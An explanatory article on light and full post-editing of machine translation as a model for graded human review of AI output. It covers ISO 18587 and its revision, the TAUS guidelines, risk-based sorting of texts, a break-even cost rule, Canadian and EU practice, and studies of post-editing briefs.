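# Light and full post-editing as a model for graded human review of AI output

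## Light and full post-editing: definitions and origins

In post-editing, a person corrects a text that software has translated. Translation buyers usually order one of two levels. Light post-editing is meant only to make the text understandable, while full post-editing is meant to make it comparable to a human translator's work. The buyer and supplier agree on the level before the work starts, based mostly on what the text is for. For example, a competitor's brochure that one engineer wants to read needs less care than a company's own user manual.

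Light and full post-editing are relevant outside translation because organisations have long used them to decide in advance how much human checking machine output will get, and to pay accordingly. The translation trade has guidelines for both levels, an international standard, and a good deal of experience of problems, some of which start with the definitions.

### The basic terms

Machine translation is the translation of text by software from one human language into another. The software can be a specialised translation system or a large language model, the type of general-purpose program behind chatbots. Raw output is machine output that no person has corrected yet. It is uneven in quality. In *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, O'Brien (2022) points out that a system may translate one sentence well, then get the meaning of the next badly wrong or drop part of it. Errors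 can also be hard to notice when the sentence is grammatical, as in O'Brien's example of a cat that is very protective of her "pups" instead of her "kittens".

A post-editor reads the original and the raw output, finds the errors, decides how to fix each one and fixes it. The International Organization for Standardization's standard on post-editing (ISO, 2017) describes the job as work with three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. A post-editor therefore has to know both languages, because someone who reads only the translation can polish it but cannot tell whether it matches the original.

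Revision is a separate step in which a second person compares the translation with the original to see whether it suits its agreed purpose. ISO 17100, the general standard for translation services, requires this step, and Audit Workshop's *Why ISO 17100 Requires Revision by a Second Person* (2026) treats it as the standard's defining feature. O'Brien calls post-editing itself "a revision task", which fairly describes the mental work, but it helps to keep the two separate when designing a review scheme. The post-editor is the first person to check the text, and a reviser, if the buyer pays for one, is the second.

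The table follows an invented line from a German maintenance manual through each stage.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Das Ventil nicht unter Druck öffnen; bei Undichtigkeit ist umgehend der Kundendienst zu verständigen. |
| Raw output | Open the valve under pressure; in case of leakiness the customer service is immediately to be informed. |
| Light post-editing | Do not open the valve under pressure; in case of leakiness the customer service is immediately to be informed. |
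| Full post-editing | Do not open the valve under pressure. If it leaks, inform customer service immediately. |

The raw output omits the German "nicht" ("not"), and its second half is awkward. A careful light post-editor restores the "not" and leaves the rest, because a technician will understand it well enough. A full post-editor also fixes the second half. A reader who doesn't know German would probably notice that "leakiness" is odd but see nothing wrong with the instruction to open a valve under pressure.

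### The ISO definitions

ISO's standard on post-editing, ISO 18587, published in April 2017, defines full post-editing as post-editing "to obtain a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation". It defines light post-editing as post-editing "to obtain a merely comprehensible text", with no attempt to match human translation.

Both definitions use human translation as a benchmark, but ISO defines it only as translation by a translator, and a translator as a person who translates, so the benchmark sets no fixed level of quality. O'Brien objects that the definition assumes human translation is always of a high standard, which is "frankly not always the case". The definition also leaves unclear which version of a human translation a fully post-edited text should match, since a translation produced under ISO 17100 has already been revised by a second person. A buyer who cares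 whether the benchmark is the translator's first version or the revised one would need to specify it in the contract.

"Light" and "full" describe the finished text rather than the amount of work, as two of O'Brien's examples show. One is a raw sentence in which pre-school teachers "could be training" to bring French, German and Polish into "early learn settings". Two quick corrections ("trained" and "learning") make the sentence flawless. The result is a full edit even though it took little effort, and a post-editor who followed light guidelines strictly would probably have changed nothing. In the other example, the raw output reads "it reiterates the instinct of modern language into the primary school curriculum". The post-editor must rebuild most of this sentence before it means anything, so even a light edit is hard work. The effort depends on how good the raw output was, which nobody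 knows for certain when they sign the agreement.

The two levels do not have equal standing in the document. ISO limits the document's scope to "full, human post-editing". Light post-editing appears only among the definitions and in Annex B, which is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, written for the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), a British trade body, explains that translation companies can obtain certification against the standard and show it to their clients. The certificate is evidence only of how a company handles full post-editing, so a buyer of light post-editing, the cheaper level, would be mistaken to rely on it.

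### "Merely comprehensible" and "good enough"

The industry association TAUS, originally the Translation Automation User Society, had written guidelines for both levels in 2010, seven years before ISO's standard appeared. The trade's usual name for the result of light post-editing is "good enough" quality. O’Brien sets out the TAUS instructions for each level side by side. At the light level, TAUS tells the post-editor to:

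- aim for a semantically correct translation, meaning one that has the right meaning;
- make sure that nothing has accidentally dropped out or crept in;
- edit offensive or culturally unacceptable content;
- apply basic spelling rules;
- keep as much of the raw output as possible.

Light post-editing does not require purely stylistic corrections or restructuring sentences just to make them flow. For full post-editing, TAUS adds correct grammar and syntax, punctuation, formatting and a check on key terminology. It still asks the post-editor to keep as much of the raw output as possible rather than start again.

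TAUS asks for accuracy in "good enough" post-editing, but ISO's definition of light post-editing, which calls for a "merely comprehensible" text, does not mention it. Both permit ugly sentences, and people in the trade often use the two terms interchangeably.

"Open the valve under pressure" is entirely comprehensible, so a post-editor who followed only ISO's definition could fix "leakiness", leave the warning reversed, and still meet the definition. The same edit would fail the TAUS guidelines on two counts, because the meaning is wrong and a word is missing.

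The gap has probably grown as machine translation has improved. When raw output was garbled, post-editors had to go back to the original to find out what a sentence was supposed to mean, and they often caught errors of meaning in the process. When the output is fluent, nothing prompts them to check the original. O'Brien reports that neural machine translation made raw output much more usable. If a text is already comprehensible, a reviewer who aims only at comprehensibility has almost nothing to do, and the remaining errors can be found only by comparing the text with the original.

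The ISO standard does mention accuracy elsewhere. Its general description of post-editing includes checking the output's accuracy as well as its comprehensibility, and O'Brien lists correspondence between source and target content among ISO's objectives for the process. Light post-editing may inherit these aims, but the standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, and Annex B offers only recommendations. People drafting a contract are more likely to copy the one-line definition than the surrounding clauses, so it is safer for the agreement to state explicitly that a lightly edited text must carry the same meaning as the original, with nothing missing or added.

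People can still disagree about which fixes are essential, so the brief, meaning the reviewer's written instructions, has to settle that. The TAUS list also has a gap, since it includes an explicit check on key terminology only at the full level. A wrong term that changed the meaning would presumably fail the test of semantic correctness anyway, but a post-editor in a hurry may not treat it as an error of meaning.

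Professional translators also generally do not want to agree to the "merely comprehensible" work of light post-editing, the cheaper level, according to O'Brien, and no buyer is really willing to admit having ordered it. A "light" or "full" label alone is therefore a poor guide to what the supplier has checked.

### Where the two levels came from

The term "post-editing" dates from the early days of machine translation, when a user sent a text to the system, waited for the translation, and then edited it. Some current tools adjust their output word by word while the translator is typing, and O'Brien expects the term, but not the task, to fall out of use eventually.

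Some users of these systems wanted gisting: they read the output only to learn roughly what the original said, and could live with the errors. Others wanted a text to publish, which meant correcting it thoroughly. Many documents fell between the two, because somebody had to read them properly and soon, but nobody would publish them. In the 1980s, the European Commission, which had begun to use the Systran translation system in the 1970s, offered its officials a rapid post-editing service for such documents. An official in a hurry could take a quickly corrected machine version instead of waiting for a full translation.

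Jeffrey Allen defined the practice more clearly in a 2003 handbook chapter on post-editing. Allen distinguished inbound texts, which come into an organisation for its own people to read, from outbound texts, which go to customers or the public. Minimal post-editing suits inbound texts, while outbound texts need maximal post-editing. Allen described rapid post-editing as making "a strictly minimal number of corrections" to documents whose information usually soon goes out of date.

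Allen's division had a safety benefit because the reader's knowledge of how the text was produced made up for part of the missing review. An official who orders a rapid post-edit knows that a machine wrote the text and that a colleague has corrected only the worst errors. If a passage looks odd or turns out to matter, the official can ask for a proper translation. A customer reading an outbound text usually knows none of this and has nobody to ask.

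ISO's 2017 definitions describe the quality of the result but don't distinguish between text coming into an organization and text going out. A supplier can therefore deliver a lightly edited text for publication without contradicting the definition of light post-editing. Anyone who builds a scheme on ISO's two levels has to specify separately who will read the text and what they will do with it, which were already part of Allen's division.

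### The revision of ISO 18587

In the introduction to the 2017 edition, ISO said it required human post-editors because no machine translation system had output equal to human translation. Within a year, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Other researchers disputed the result, but the systems have improved a great deal since, and a blanket claim that machines are worse no longer justifies a rule that a person must check everything. The better argument for review is that a good system still makes occasional serious errors, and in some texts one such error is too many, which is a reason to choose the level of review text by text.

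The revision moves in this direction. Crossley recounts that ISO reviewed the standard in 2022 and left it unchanged because there was no majority for revising it. The national experts went ahead with a revision anyway in October 2023, because translators increasingly used hybrid workflows that mix human translation, stored translations and machine output. ISO 17100 is going through a similar overhaul. In its summary of an April 2026 webinar on the two standards, ATC (2026) reported that both were changing to cover AI-driven work.

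The drafters wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to make clear that the standard covered generative AI. In 2025, Crossley reported that ISO's rules did not allow a change of title and scope in an existing standard, and that the group had given up the idea. The 2026 draft is nevertheless titled "Post-editing of non-human translation output", so the group evidently found a way. On its page for the draft, *BS ISO 18587*, the British standards body BSI gives the scope as "human post-editing of non-human translation output", without the word "full" that limited the 2017 edition. The scope still excludes how the translation systems work.

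Crossley reports that the new approach keeps the distinction between light and full post-editing, and that full post-editing still means quality comparable to human translation. The customer's specifications now guide the choice between them, with more emphasis on needs analysis and risk assessment. The draft's table of contents, published by the German standards body DIN (2026), supports this account by placing a clause on the types and levels of post-editing in the chapter on customer requirements. Revision also has its own clause, which it did not have in 2017.

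The annexes have changed more than the main text. One new annex introduces generative AI and large language models. Another, about five pages long, covers suitability analysis and lists questions for deciding whether a text should go through non-human translation and post-editing. A third covers quality estimation, in which a program predicts how good a translation is without comparing it with a human reference translation. Light post-editing is again covered in an informative annex, which is one page long. Dropping "full" from the scope may in principle bring light post-editing into the standard, but the detailed guidance on it is still optional.

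The draft has moved more slowly than expected. Crossley gave October 2026 as the likely publication date, but ISO (2026) closed comments on a second committee draft only on 29 March 2026, and DIN (2026) held the German public enquiry on the next version, ISO/DIS 18587:2026, from 11 September to 11 November. According to ISO's August bulletin (ISO, 2026), a draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. The final draft then faces a confirmation vote with the same threshold. There was no sign of a published new edition by early December 2026, which is unsurprising less than a month after the enquiry closed, so the 2017 edition is almost certainly still in force. Since the two editions differ in scope, a contract that refers to ISO 18587 should give the year.

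## Sorting work by use and by the harm an error could do

If the customer's needs determine the level of post-editing, someone has to look at each text, or each type of text, before the work starts and decide how much checking it will get. *Risk management and post-editing competence* (Nitzke, Hansen-Schirra and Canfora, 2019) presents a decision tree for this, intended mainly for customers and project managers. Every path ends in one of four recommendations: use the raw output, order light post-editing, order full post-editing, or do not use machine translation.

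### The decision tree

The first step in the decision tree is to decide whether machine translation is an option for the text. Novels, slogans and marketing copy are usually unsuitable, because machine output tends to follow the original closely and a good translation of such texts often has to depart from it. A text is also unsuitable if it carries more risk than the organisation is willing to take. Unsuitable texts go to a human translator.

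Nitzke and colleagues draw on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to judge the risk. The person sorting the texts lists the possible consequences of a bad translation (a damaged reputation, a lawsuit, property damage, an injury), estimates how likely each one is, and puts the text in a category. Light post-editing or none can be enough for low-risk texts, while high-risk texts may suit full post-editing. For very high-risk texts, the customer has to decide whether full post-editing plus revision would be safe enough. Even if it would, a human translation may cost less than post-editing with all the checks.

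The next step is to check whether the organisation has a suitable translation system. If it has a good one of its own, it can move on. Otherwise, it needs either enough earlier translations to train or improve a system, or an outside service to which it can send the text without exposing confidential information. If it has none of these, the answer is again not to use machine translation. This step is partly meant to protect confidentiality, which post-editing cannot restore. According to the article, carelessly uploading sensitive material may hurt the customer much more than a poor translation would.

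The sorter then considers how many people will read the text. For one reader or a few, the tree suggests light post-editing or none. For many readers, the choice depends on the quality required. Low requirements again lead to light post-editing or raw output, and very high ones may lead back to a human translator. For requirements in between, the sorter considers the risks again, and riskier texts should get more thorough post-editing. A tight deadline or a shortage of translators can still change the level of post-editing.

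The last step in the tree, before someone writes the brief, is to check whether the text is in controlled language, meaning that its author followed rules restricting vocabulary and sentence structure. Such a text should produce cleaner raw output, which favours light post-editing.

Two of these steps are weak. The number of readers is a poor guide to harm, since an error that reaches only one technician can lead them to open a valve under pressure. The controlled-language step was already out of date in 2019. The same article cites research by Marzouk and Hansen-Schirra, who found that controlled language improved the output of older types of translation system but made no difference to neural machine translation.

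### How experienced buyers and suppliers decide

The Mainz researchers later checked the tree against practice. In *Decisions in projects using machine translation and post-editing*, Nitzke, Canfora and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who make these decisions, 15 in Germany, three in Switzerland and one in France. Twelve worked for translation companies and seven for in-house language departments, in fields such as aerospace and medical technology. All came from the high end of the market. They rated how important each factor in the tree was to their decision for or against machine translation, from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important).

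| Factor | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality required of the final text | 3.60 | 0.51 |
| Risks in the source text | 2.93 | 1.33 |
| Sensitivity of the source text | 2.87 | 1.64 |
| Availability of a translation system | 2.67 | 1.35 |
| Time pressure | 2.53 | 1.30 |
| Text is for publication | 2.13 | 1.46 |
| Availability of human translators | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Number of readers | 1.20 | 1.15 |

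The interviewees agreed about quality but little else, and they differed most on sensitivity. One gave it zero points, reasoning that the company's contracts guaranteed closed systems, while another refused to use machine translation for sensitive texts whatever the provider promised. Both knew about the risk of a leak but differed in how much of it they would accept. Nitzke and colleagues conclude that a sorting scheme must account for the organisation's attitude to risk as well as the properties of the text.

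Light post-editing was rare. Of the 19 interviewees, seven always used full post-editing, four used light post-editing very rarely, and six used it only when a client requested it. Machine translation was also less common than the researchers had expected. Fourteen interviewees used it in less than a fifth of their projects or not at all, and seven other people had declined an interview because they did not use it. Those who used it charged about 25% less on average than for translation without it, and nearly all added further quality checks, usually a revision. Many set a policy for a client or a type of document and kept to it, rather than deciding text by text.

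These answers are weak evidence against light post-editing itself. People who sell expensive translations to manufacturers are less likely than other sellers to offer cheap ones, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have given the answers that sounded most responsible. Agencies that handle bulk work might have answered quite differently. But the study does suggest that light post-editing tends to fall out of use where errors could do serious damage and the buyer knows it.

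The researchers cut the decision tree to four questions. Is the source text suitable, meaning not sensitive, low in risk and of a type and language that machines handle well? Is the system reliable, both in its output and in protecting the data? What is the translation for? How good does it have to be? If the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", machine translation is ruled out. If both answers are "yes", raw output is enough for gisting, light post-editing for modest expectations, and full post-editing with further quality checks for a text that should match human translation. The researchers dropped the questions about the number of readers and about time and staff. Dropping the question about readers fits the ratings. The case for dropping time pressure is weaker, because it scored only 0.14 below the availability of a system, which they kept.

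The revision also changed the role of risk in the decision tree. In the 2019 version, a risky text could be machine-translated if it then got full post-editing. Now a text must be low-risk to pass the first question, and its purpose and required quality determine the depth of review. This matches the practice of cautious firms, but it is less useful to an organisation that already machine-translates risky texts and has to decide how closely to check them.

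### The problem of warning messages

Both versions of the tree face the same difficulty because the texts best suited to machine translation can be the most dangerous to get wrong. Nitzke and colleagues give the example of warning messages. Machine translation works well on repetitive, literal, rule-bound writing. A rule of thumb in the trade is that if a text suits a translation memory, a database that suggests earlier translations when a sentence recurs, it also suits machine translation. Technical writers deliberately make warnings repetitive and literal so that nobody misunderstands them. Warnings would therefore go to machine translation if sorted only by type of text, but not if sorted only by the consequences of an error.

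The risk check at the start of the 2019 tree should catch warnings, but it will miss them if the sorter has classified the whole manual as routine technical documentation. The controlled-language step then favours light post-editing for them. One interviewee in the 2024 study avoided this by refusing machine translation for technical documentation in which a small mistake could endanger the reader. That is safe, but it gives up the savings from machine translation on the rest of the manual.

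Sorting smaller pieces would probably work better. In the presentation *Hand in 01101000 01100001 01101110 01100100 with the Machine*, Mallette (2022), the innovation director of Canada's federal Translation Bureau, recommended identifying content by segment (usually a sentence) rather than by project. A manual's description of the pump could then get light post-editing, while its warnings got full post-editing and a revision. This should cost less than it sounds because warnings repeat, so a company can have each standard warning checked thoroughly once, store the approved translation and reuse it. But any error the check misses will appear in every manual that contains the warning.

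Machine translation is sometimes a reasonable choice even for safety messages. Mallette recalled the machine translation of weather alerts as a "bright spot" in the Bureau's otherwise outdated operation of a dozen years earlier. Alerts have a narrow vocabulary, and even a perfect translation is useless if it arrives after the storm.

### Questions to ask about a text

To judge how much harm an error could do, the sorter has to find out how people will use the text after delivery. The type of text and its number of readers are easy to establish, but they don't indicate much about harm.

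Work can be sorted partly by who will read it. Readers inside the organisation can query a doubtful passage, as the Commission's officials could. Nitzke and colleagues describe a customer service department where an employee reads the raw translation of a customer's message to work out the problem. The employee replies with instructions that the company has already prepared in the customer's language, so only the employee relies on an unchecked translation. If the raw output makes no sense, the employee orders a better version.

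How much review a text needs depends on what the reader will do with it. An engineer who skims a competitor's brochure may not act on it at all. If the same engineer later designs a part around a pressure rating from the brochure, the original level of review is no longer enough, even though the text hasn't changed. Whoever orders a light edit should therefore say what the text is for, and ask whether that edit is still enough before using the text for something else.

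Whether a reader could notice an error depends partly on whether they can read the original. Someone who can't is as unlikely to spot a wrong date or figure as the missing "not" in the valve instruction. Expertise helps up to a point, since a specialist may question an impossible number but has no reason to question one that is plausible but wrong.

Work can be sorted by whether the harm from an error can be undone. If an invitation gives the wrong room, people arrive late and annoyed. A company can reprint a faulty brochure at some expense, but it may not be able to get out of a contract it has signed. If faulty instructions lead to a burn, correcting the text won't heal it.

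The 2019 article treats a short period of use as a reason for less editing, because somebody may replace the text before the editing has been worth the effort. That makes sense for forum posts. A text that stays in use for ten years is worth more care because it has longer to mislead people. But short-lived texts can also do harm. A notice telling residents to boil their water is out of date within days, but an error in it can do all its damage on the first day.

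Whoever sorts the work shouldn't average the answers. Even if the valve instruction went to only one in-house expert for a single repair next week, it would still need full review, because the expert would act on it and could not see the error or reverse the result.

### A break-even rule

With a rough figure for the harm, the sorter can compare the levels by arithmetic. Write *c* for the cost of reviewing a text, *p* for the chance that a serious error survives the review, and *H* for the harm, in money, that such an error would do. Full review is the better choice when

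(*p*<sub>light</sub> − *p*<sub>full</sub>) × *H* > *c*<sub>full</sub> − *c*<sub>light</sub>

In words, the fall in the chance of a serious error, times the harm, has to exceed the extra cost.

Suppose light review costs 20 dollars and leaves a 2% chance of a serious error, while full review costs 60 dollars and leaves a 0.5% chance. Full review costs 40 dollars more and lowers the chance of a serious error by 1.5 percentage points, so it is cheaper overall if the error would do more than about 2,667 dollars of harm (40 divided by 0.015). Below that amount, light review is cheaper. If the error would do 1,000 dollars of harm, light review costs 40 dollars in total (20 for the work and 20 in expected harm) and full review costs 65. At 10,000 dollars of harm, the totals are 220 and 110.

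The same calculation works for any pair of neighbouring levels. The next table adds raw output, which costs nothing to review, and a second reviewer for another 30 dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Review level | Cost of review | Chance of a serious error | Cheapest when the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | below $250 |
| Light | $20 | 2% | $250 to $2,667 |
| Full | $60 | 0.5% | $2,667 to $10,000 |
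| Full plus second reviewer | $90 | 0.2% | above $10,000 |

The estimate of harm has to include everyone the error reaches. A mistake that costs each reader 50 dollars passes the 2,667-dollar mark at the 54th reader. The number of readers matters because it multiplies the harm, but a small readership doesn't justify a light edit if the harm to each person is large.

The thresholds depend heavily on figures that few organisations have measured. If full review lowered the chance of a serious error only from 2% to 1.5%, the break-even point would rise to 8,000 dollars. If the raw output were so good that full review cost just 5 dollars more than light review, the break-even point would drop to 333 dollars. A sorter without data on missed errors should try a range of plausible values, and if the recommended level changes within that range, the more thorough level is the safer choice.

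The rule counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10 million dollars the same as a certain loss of 10,000, although the larger loss might bankrupt the company. It leaves out delay, which mattered for the weather alerts, and confidentiality, which no level of review protects. It also puts a monetary value on injuries and on legal rights that an organisation may not be entitled to trade away. A buyer using the rule may also count only its own losses, and not those of readers who have no say in the decision.

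Light review can also do harm later, because organisations train translation systems on their past translations, including post-edited ones. Mallette asked how good the training data would be in five years if post-editors aimed only at "good enough" quality, and the answer on the slide was "degraded NMT [neural machine translation] quality by design". The presentation's advice was to edit more than the current text requires. An organisation that trains its own system has reason to do this, though the buyer of a single document does not. A cheaper option for the organisation is to keep lightly edited texts out of the training data.

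### How public bodies sort their texts

Canada's federal government has a scheme with essentially two outcomes. Its Translation Bureau built GCtranslate, an AI tool for translating between English and French, and the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced the full rollout in June. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, dated 21 May 2026, makes GCtranslate the default AI translation tool for routine internal texts. It requires a professional translator to review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers.

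The Bureau's own advice is more searching. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* tells public servants to consider, before they start, whether an error could:

- harm their own or the organisation's reputation;
- give someone false information;
- lead to complaints or legal action;
- endanger health or safety;
- violate someone's language rights.

A single "yes" means that they should have a professional review the machine's version or translate the whole text. Slides about the Translation Bureau's tool, *GCtranslate*, list informal emails, Teams messages, personal notes, and invitations to and minutes of internal meetings as suitable for AI translation. Errors could be serious in laws, Cabinet documents, strategic plans and anything for public release, including health and safety advisories, so warnings call for professional review however repetitive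 they are.

The notice and the Bureau's questions can give different answers for the same text because the notice's examples of high impact depend on who the reader is, while the questions concern what an error would do. A maintenance procedure for a government workshop is internal and arguably routine, so under the notice it could go out with no professional review, yet it plainly fails the question about safety. The notice strongly recommends reviewing GCtranslate output for equal quality in both languages, but it makes professional review compulsory only for high-impact texts. Making the Bureau's questions the compulsory test would be safer. It would still be a problem that the person answering them often wrote the text, may be in a hurry and may not read the other language well.

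Budgets also affect who does the sorting. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reported that the Bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years through attrition, as departments turn to free internet tools and their own AI tools. The union pointed out that more than 90% of federal translation goes from English into French, so French speakers feel most of any loss of quality. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. An error count would show whether the sorting failed only if it separated mistakes in chat messages from mistakes in texts that should have gone to a professional.

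The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) sort texts by purpose in more detail, into legal documents, policy and administrative documents, information for the public, and incoming material from member states. They require accuracy in all four categories but vary the style. Contractors must keep the original's sentence boundaries in EU legal acts, but in a press release they may split sentences and rewrite headlines to make them catchy. Incoming documents, mainly for internal use, have the least demanding standard, but even these must be translated accurately because they often feed directly into draft laws.

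Most of the Commission's machine translation never goes through this scheme. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) reports that in 2024 its translation service produced 2.34 million pages, while eTranslation, its machine translation system, delivered 763.5 million pages of raw output to users inside and outside the EU institutions. The Commission intends raw output to give readers the general idea of a document or its translators a starting point. Because there are more than 300 raw pages for every page from the service, individual users do nearly all of the sorting when they decide whether the raw version is good enough.

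The EU's agencies can buy the levels separately. Their supplier, the Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union, added light post-editing in December 2021. The Centre's client brochure, *Automatic Translation & Light Post-Editing*, recommends automatic translation for grasping a text's overall message or for internal records. Light post-editing adds a linguist who corrects meaning and spelling but not style, much as under the TAUS guidelines. The Centre's *Translation of documents* describes this level as for texts "not intended for publication". It involves one linguist, while the standard service always has two, according to the Centre's *The Centre offers light post-editing as of December* (2021). An agency that chooses the cheaper level therefore gives up the second check on accuracy as well as corrections to style, and it should count both when it estimates how many serious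 errors will get through.

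## Writing instructions for each level of review

A reviewer asked for "light post-editing" still has to decide whether to fix a misused article, inconsistent names for the same part, or a date in American order. The brief should specify in advance how to handle such cases.

### What light and full briefs ask for

Most translation companies keep their briefs private. Hu and Cadwell (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Post-editing Guidelines*, compared five published sets of guidelines: one from TAUS, one from Lee Densmer, a manager at the translation company Moravia, and three from academics. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, compared four, including ISO's, against a standard list of translation errors. Both authors work for Welocalize, a large translation company. The usual instructions are roughly these:

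| | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The meaning must match the original | The meaning must match the original |
| Omissions and additions | Restore what is missing, remove what is extra | Restore what is missing, remove what is extra |
| Terminology | Don't spend time researching terms | Use the correct terms, and the client's where it has them |
| Grammar | Correct it where it affects the meaning | Correct all of it |
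| Style | Leave it alone | Guidelines disagree |
| Layout | Rarely mentioned | Formatting must be correct |

The instructions on accuracy and omissions are the same at both levels. A light post-editor therefore has to compare every sentence with the original, just as a full post-editor does, and saves time only by correcting less.

Companies disagree on which text post-editors should read first. Semantix's *How to work with light post-editing*, a translation company's instructions to its post-editors, has them read the machine translation, note whether it seems to make sense, and then read the original. Unbabel's *Dutch Tips for post editing* puts the original first, because a translation can read well and still mean something else. Unbabel's order is safer for fluent output. Someone who has just read "nicht" in the German valve instruction is more likely to notice that the English leaves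 it out.

Guidelines for light post-editing differ mostly on terminology and grammar. In a 2010 tutorial, O'Brien told post-editors not to research terms, whereas Densmer wants terms to be consistent. Most published guidelines tolerate imperfect grammar, but Semantix requires correct grammar and syntax even in a light edit. Semantix also forbids post-editors from paying attention to consistent terminology. This is risky in a manual, where a technician may think that two names for one valve refer to two valves.

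The sources disagree about style in full post-editing and about how good the result should be. O'Brien's tutorial told post-editors to ignore stylistic problems, while ISO expects them to follow the client's style guide. TAUS and Densmer want a text as good as a human translation, but the academics O'Brien and Mesa-Lao expected only medium quality. Densmer also warned that reaching human quality might take more effort than translating from scratch.

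None of the four light guidelines in Nunziatini and Marg's comparison covers the format of dates, currencies or measurements, and only one of the full guidelines does. Format is often cosmetic, but "03/04/2027" means 3 April to a British reader and 4 March to an American one. In German, "1.500 mg" is one and a half grams, but an English reader may take it for one and a half milligrams. If a light brief includes an instruction to ignore formatting, it needs an exception for any format that changes the value.

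### "Light" as an amount of work

O'Brien's examples showed that reaching the quality expected of light post-editing can take a lot of work, while reaching that of full post-editing can take very little. Nunziatini and Marg often meet clients and linguists who assume that light post-editing means little work and full post-editing means a lot. Suppose a company wants its customers' online comments translated into Spanish and Finnish. The raw machine translation is good in Spanish but poor in Finnish, so someone orders light post-editing for Spanish and full post-editing for Finnish.

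This confuses the starting point with the goal. If both groups of readers will use the comments the same way, both texts need the same level of post-editing, and the Finnish one will take longer. The mistaken order gives the Finnish readers a more polished text than they need. The Spanish post-editor may also take "light" as permission to skim, which is risky when the output is fluent.

To prevent this, the brief should describe the finished text without giving an expected number of changes. Payment terms can still cause the same misreading. Semantix pays for light post-editing by the word and estimates that it goes about twice as fast as ordinary translation. Those terms may be fair for Spanish, but a Finnish post-editor would have to work for less per hour or miss errors.

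### Listing the errors a text may contain

Nunziatini and Marg find "light" and "full" too abstract to work from. For each job, Welocalize and the client go through the DQF-MQM catalogue of error types and agree on which ones the delivered text may contain. The catalogue covers accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, design, local conventions such as date formats, and cultural references.

The company begins with a standard set of checks for the type of text. For users' comments, the set may cover only whether the meaning comes across, while for marketing it includes the brand's style and tone. The company still calls these sets light, medium and full. It then adds or removes error types for the client and agrees with them how many errors of each type are tolerable. The linguists who later assess the work use the same list, so they should not penalise a post-editor for leaving an error the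 client agreed to accept.

Nunziatini and Marg describe three clients. The first had a fixed budget and wanted an accurate translation of a knowledge base of support articles. Light post-editing met most of these needs, but product names had to stay in English, and the translation system had translated an unfamiliar one literally into Portuguese. Standard instructions for light post-editing might have allowed that error to remain. Welocalize gave the post-editors a list of names to leave untranslated, trained them, and still classed the job as light post-editing.

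The second client wanted medium post-editing for its online help, meaning an accurate and usable text without lengthy research into terms. It also wanted a formal tone. The raw Spanish output addressed the user with the informal "tú", which was accurate but didn't fit the client's brand, so the post-editors changed it to "usted".

The third client's text came from a software interface and its user help. Welocalize would normally recommend medium post-editing for such text, but the client wanted its own terms, punctuation and tone throughout. This added so much work that Welocalize reclassified the job as full post-editing and told the post-editors to put the client's style ahead of their usual aim of keeping as much raw output as possible.

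All three clients asked for more than the standard set. This fits Densmer's complaint that many clients want the quality of full post-editing at the price and speed of light post-editing. With an itemised list, the supplier can at least identify the extra work and charge for it.

All the additions also protected the client's brand. A client who knows little about translation errors may not think to ask about decimal points, so the supplier should put dangerous errors on every list. Nunziatini and Marg acknowledge that buyers struggle with error categories, and suggest showing them samples of their own text edited to different levels. For post-editors, they recommend a call before the project, a short questionnaire to check that everyone has understood, and a written summary.

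Once work is under way, Welocalize measures how much each post-editor changes and looks more closely when the figure is unusually high or low for the language and type of text. This will catch a post-editor who rewrites everything, but probably not one who misses a single "not". The paper is the company's account of its own practice and gives no figures on whether the lists improved quality or saved time.

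### How trainees interpret a brief

The few experiments on guidelines are small and mostly involve students. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, describe a 2014 study in which Flanagan and Christensen gave the TAUS guidelines to three trainee translators. They examined the trainees' edited texts, essays about the task and follow-up interviews. The trainees understood the instructions on grammar, syntax and meaning, but interpreted those on style differently. They reported spending a lot of time on stylistic changes they later considered unnecessary. Flanagan and Christensen attributed the difficulties mainly to gaps in the trainees' skills, and partly to conflicts in the wording of the guidelines.

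Koponen and Salmi counted the edits in their own study. In 2016, 16 translation students in Helsinki post-edited a 385-word BBC text about how to send in material, which three translation systems had put into Finnish. The researchers analysed the work of the five students whose main language pair was English and Finnish. The light brief, based on a draft of the ISO standard, told them to:

- use as much of the raw output as possible;
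- convey the correct meaning in correct grammar;
- check for extra or missing information;
- restructure a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear;
- follow Finnish spelling and punctuation.

The five students made 679 edits in 1,715 words and punctuation marks. The researchers judged 271 of the edits (40%) unnecessary, and 36 of those introduced a new error. The students also missed 36 necessary corrections. Most of these concerned only the language, but four left information out. The student who made the fewest edits had the highest proportion of correct and necessary ones, but also accounted for more than half of the missed corrections.

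All five students noticed the worst error. The BBC promised to publish contributors' names "unless you ask us not to", but the Finnish read roughly "unless you ask us to be". Each student repaired it differently, and one repair was ungrammatical.

Five students and one short text are not enough to predict how professionals would behave, and only Koponen and Salmi judged which edits were necessary. But they cite a larger doctoral study by de Almeida that found a similar pattern. Depending on the language, 16% to 25% of the cases in that study were changes of preference, and in 11% to 15% the post-editor failed to make an essential correction.

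Trainees don't always edit too much. *What counts as useful advice in a university post-editing training context?* (Depraetere, 2010) found that ten trainees kept changes of style and phrasing to a minimum. Most errors in their texts were wordings that followed the original too literally or lost some of its meaning.

A brief therefore needs to list what to leave alone as well as what to fix, and both lists should suit the language. In the Finnish study, 80% of the changes to word order and 70% of the deletions were unnecessary, because Finnish word order is fairly free and many of the deleted pronouns were optional. The instruction "Leave word order and pronouns alone unless the meaning is wrong" would have helped those students more than "avoid stylistic changes".

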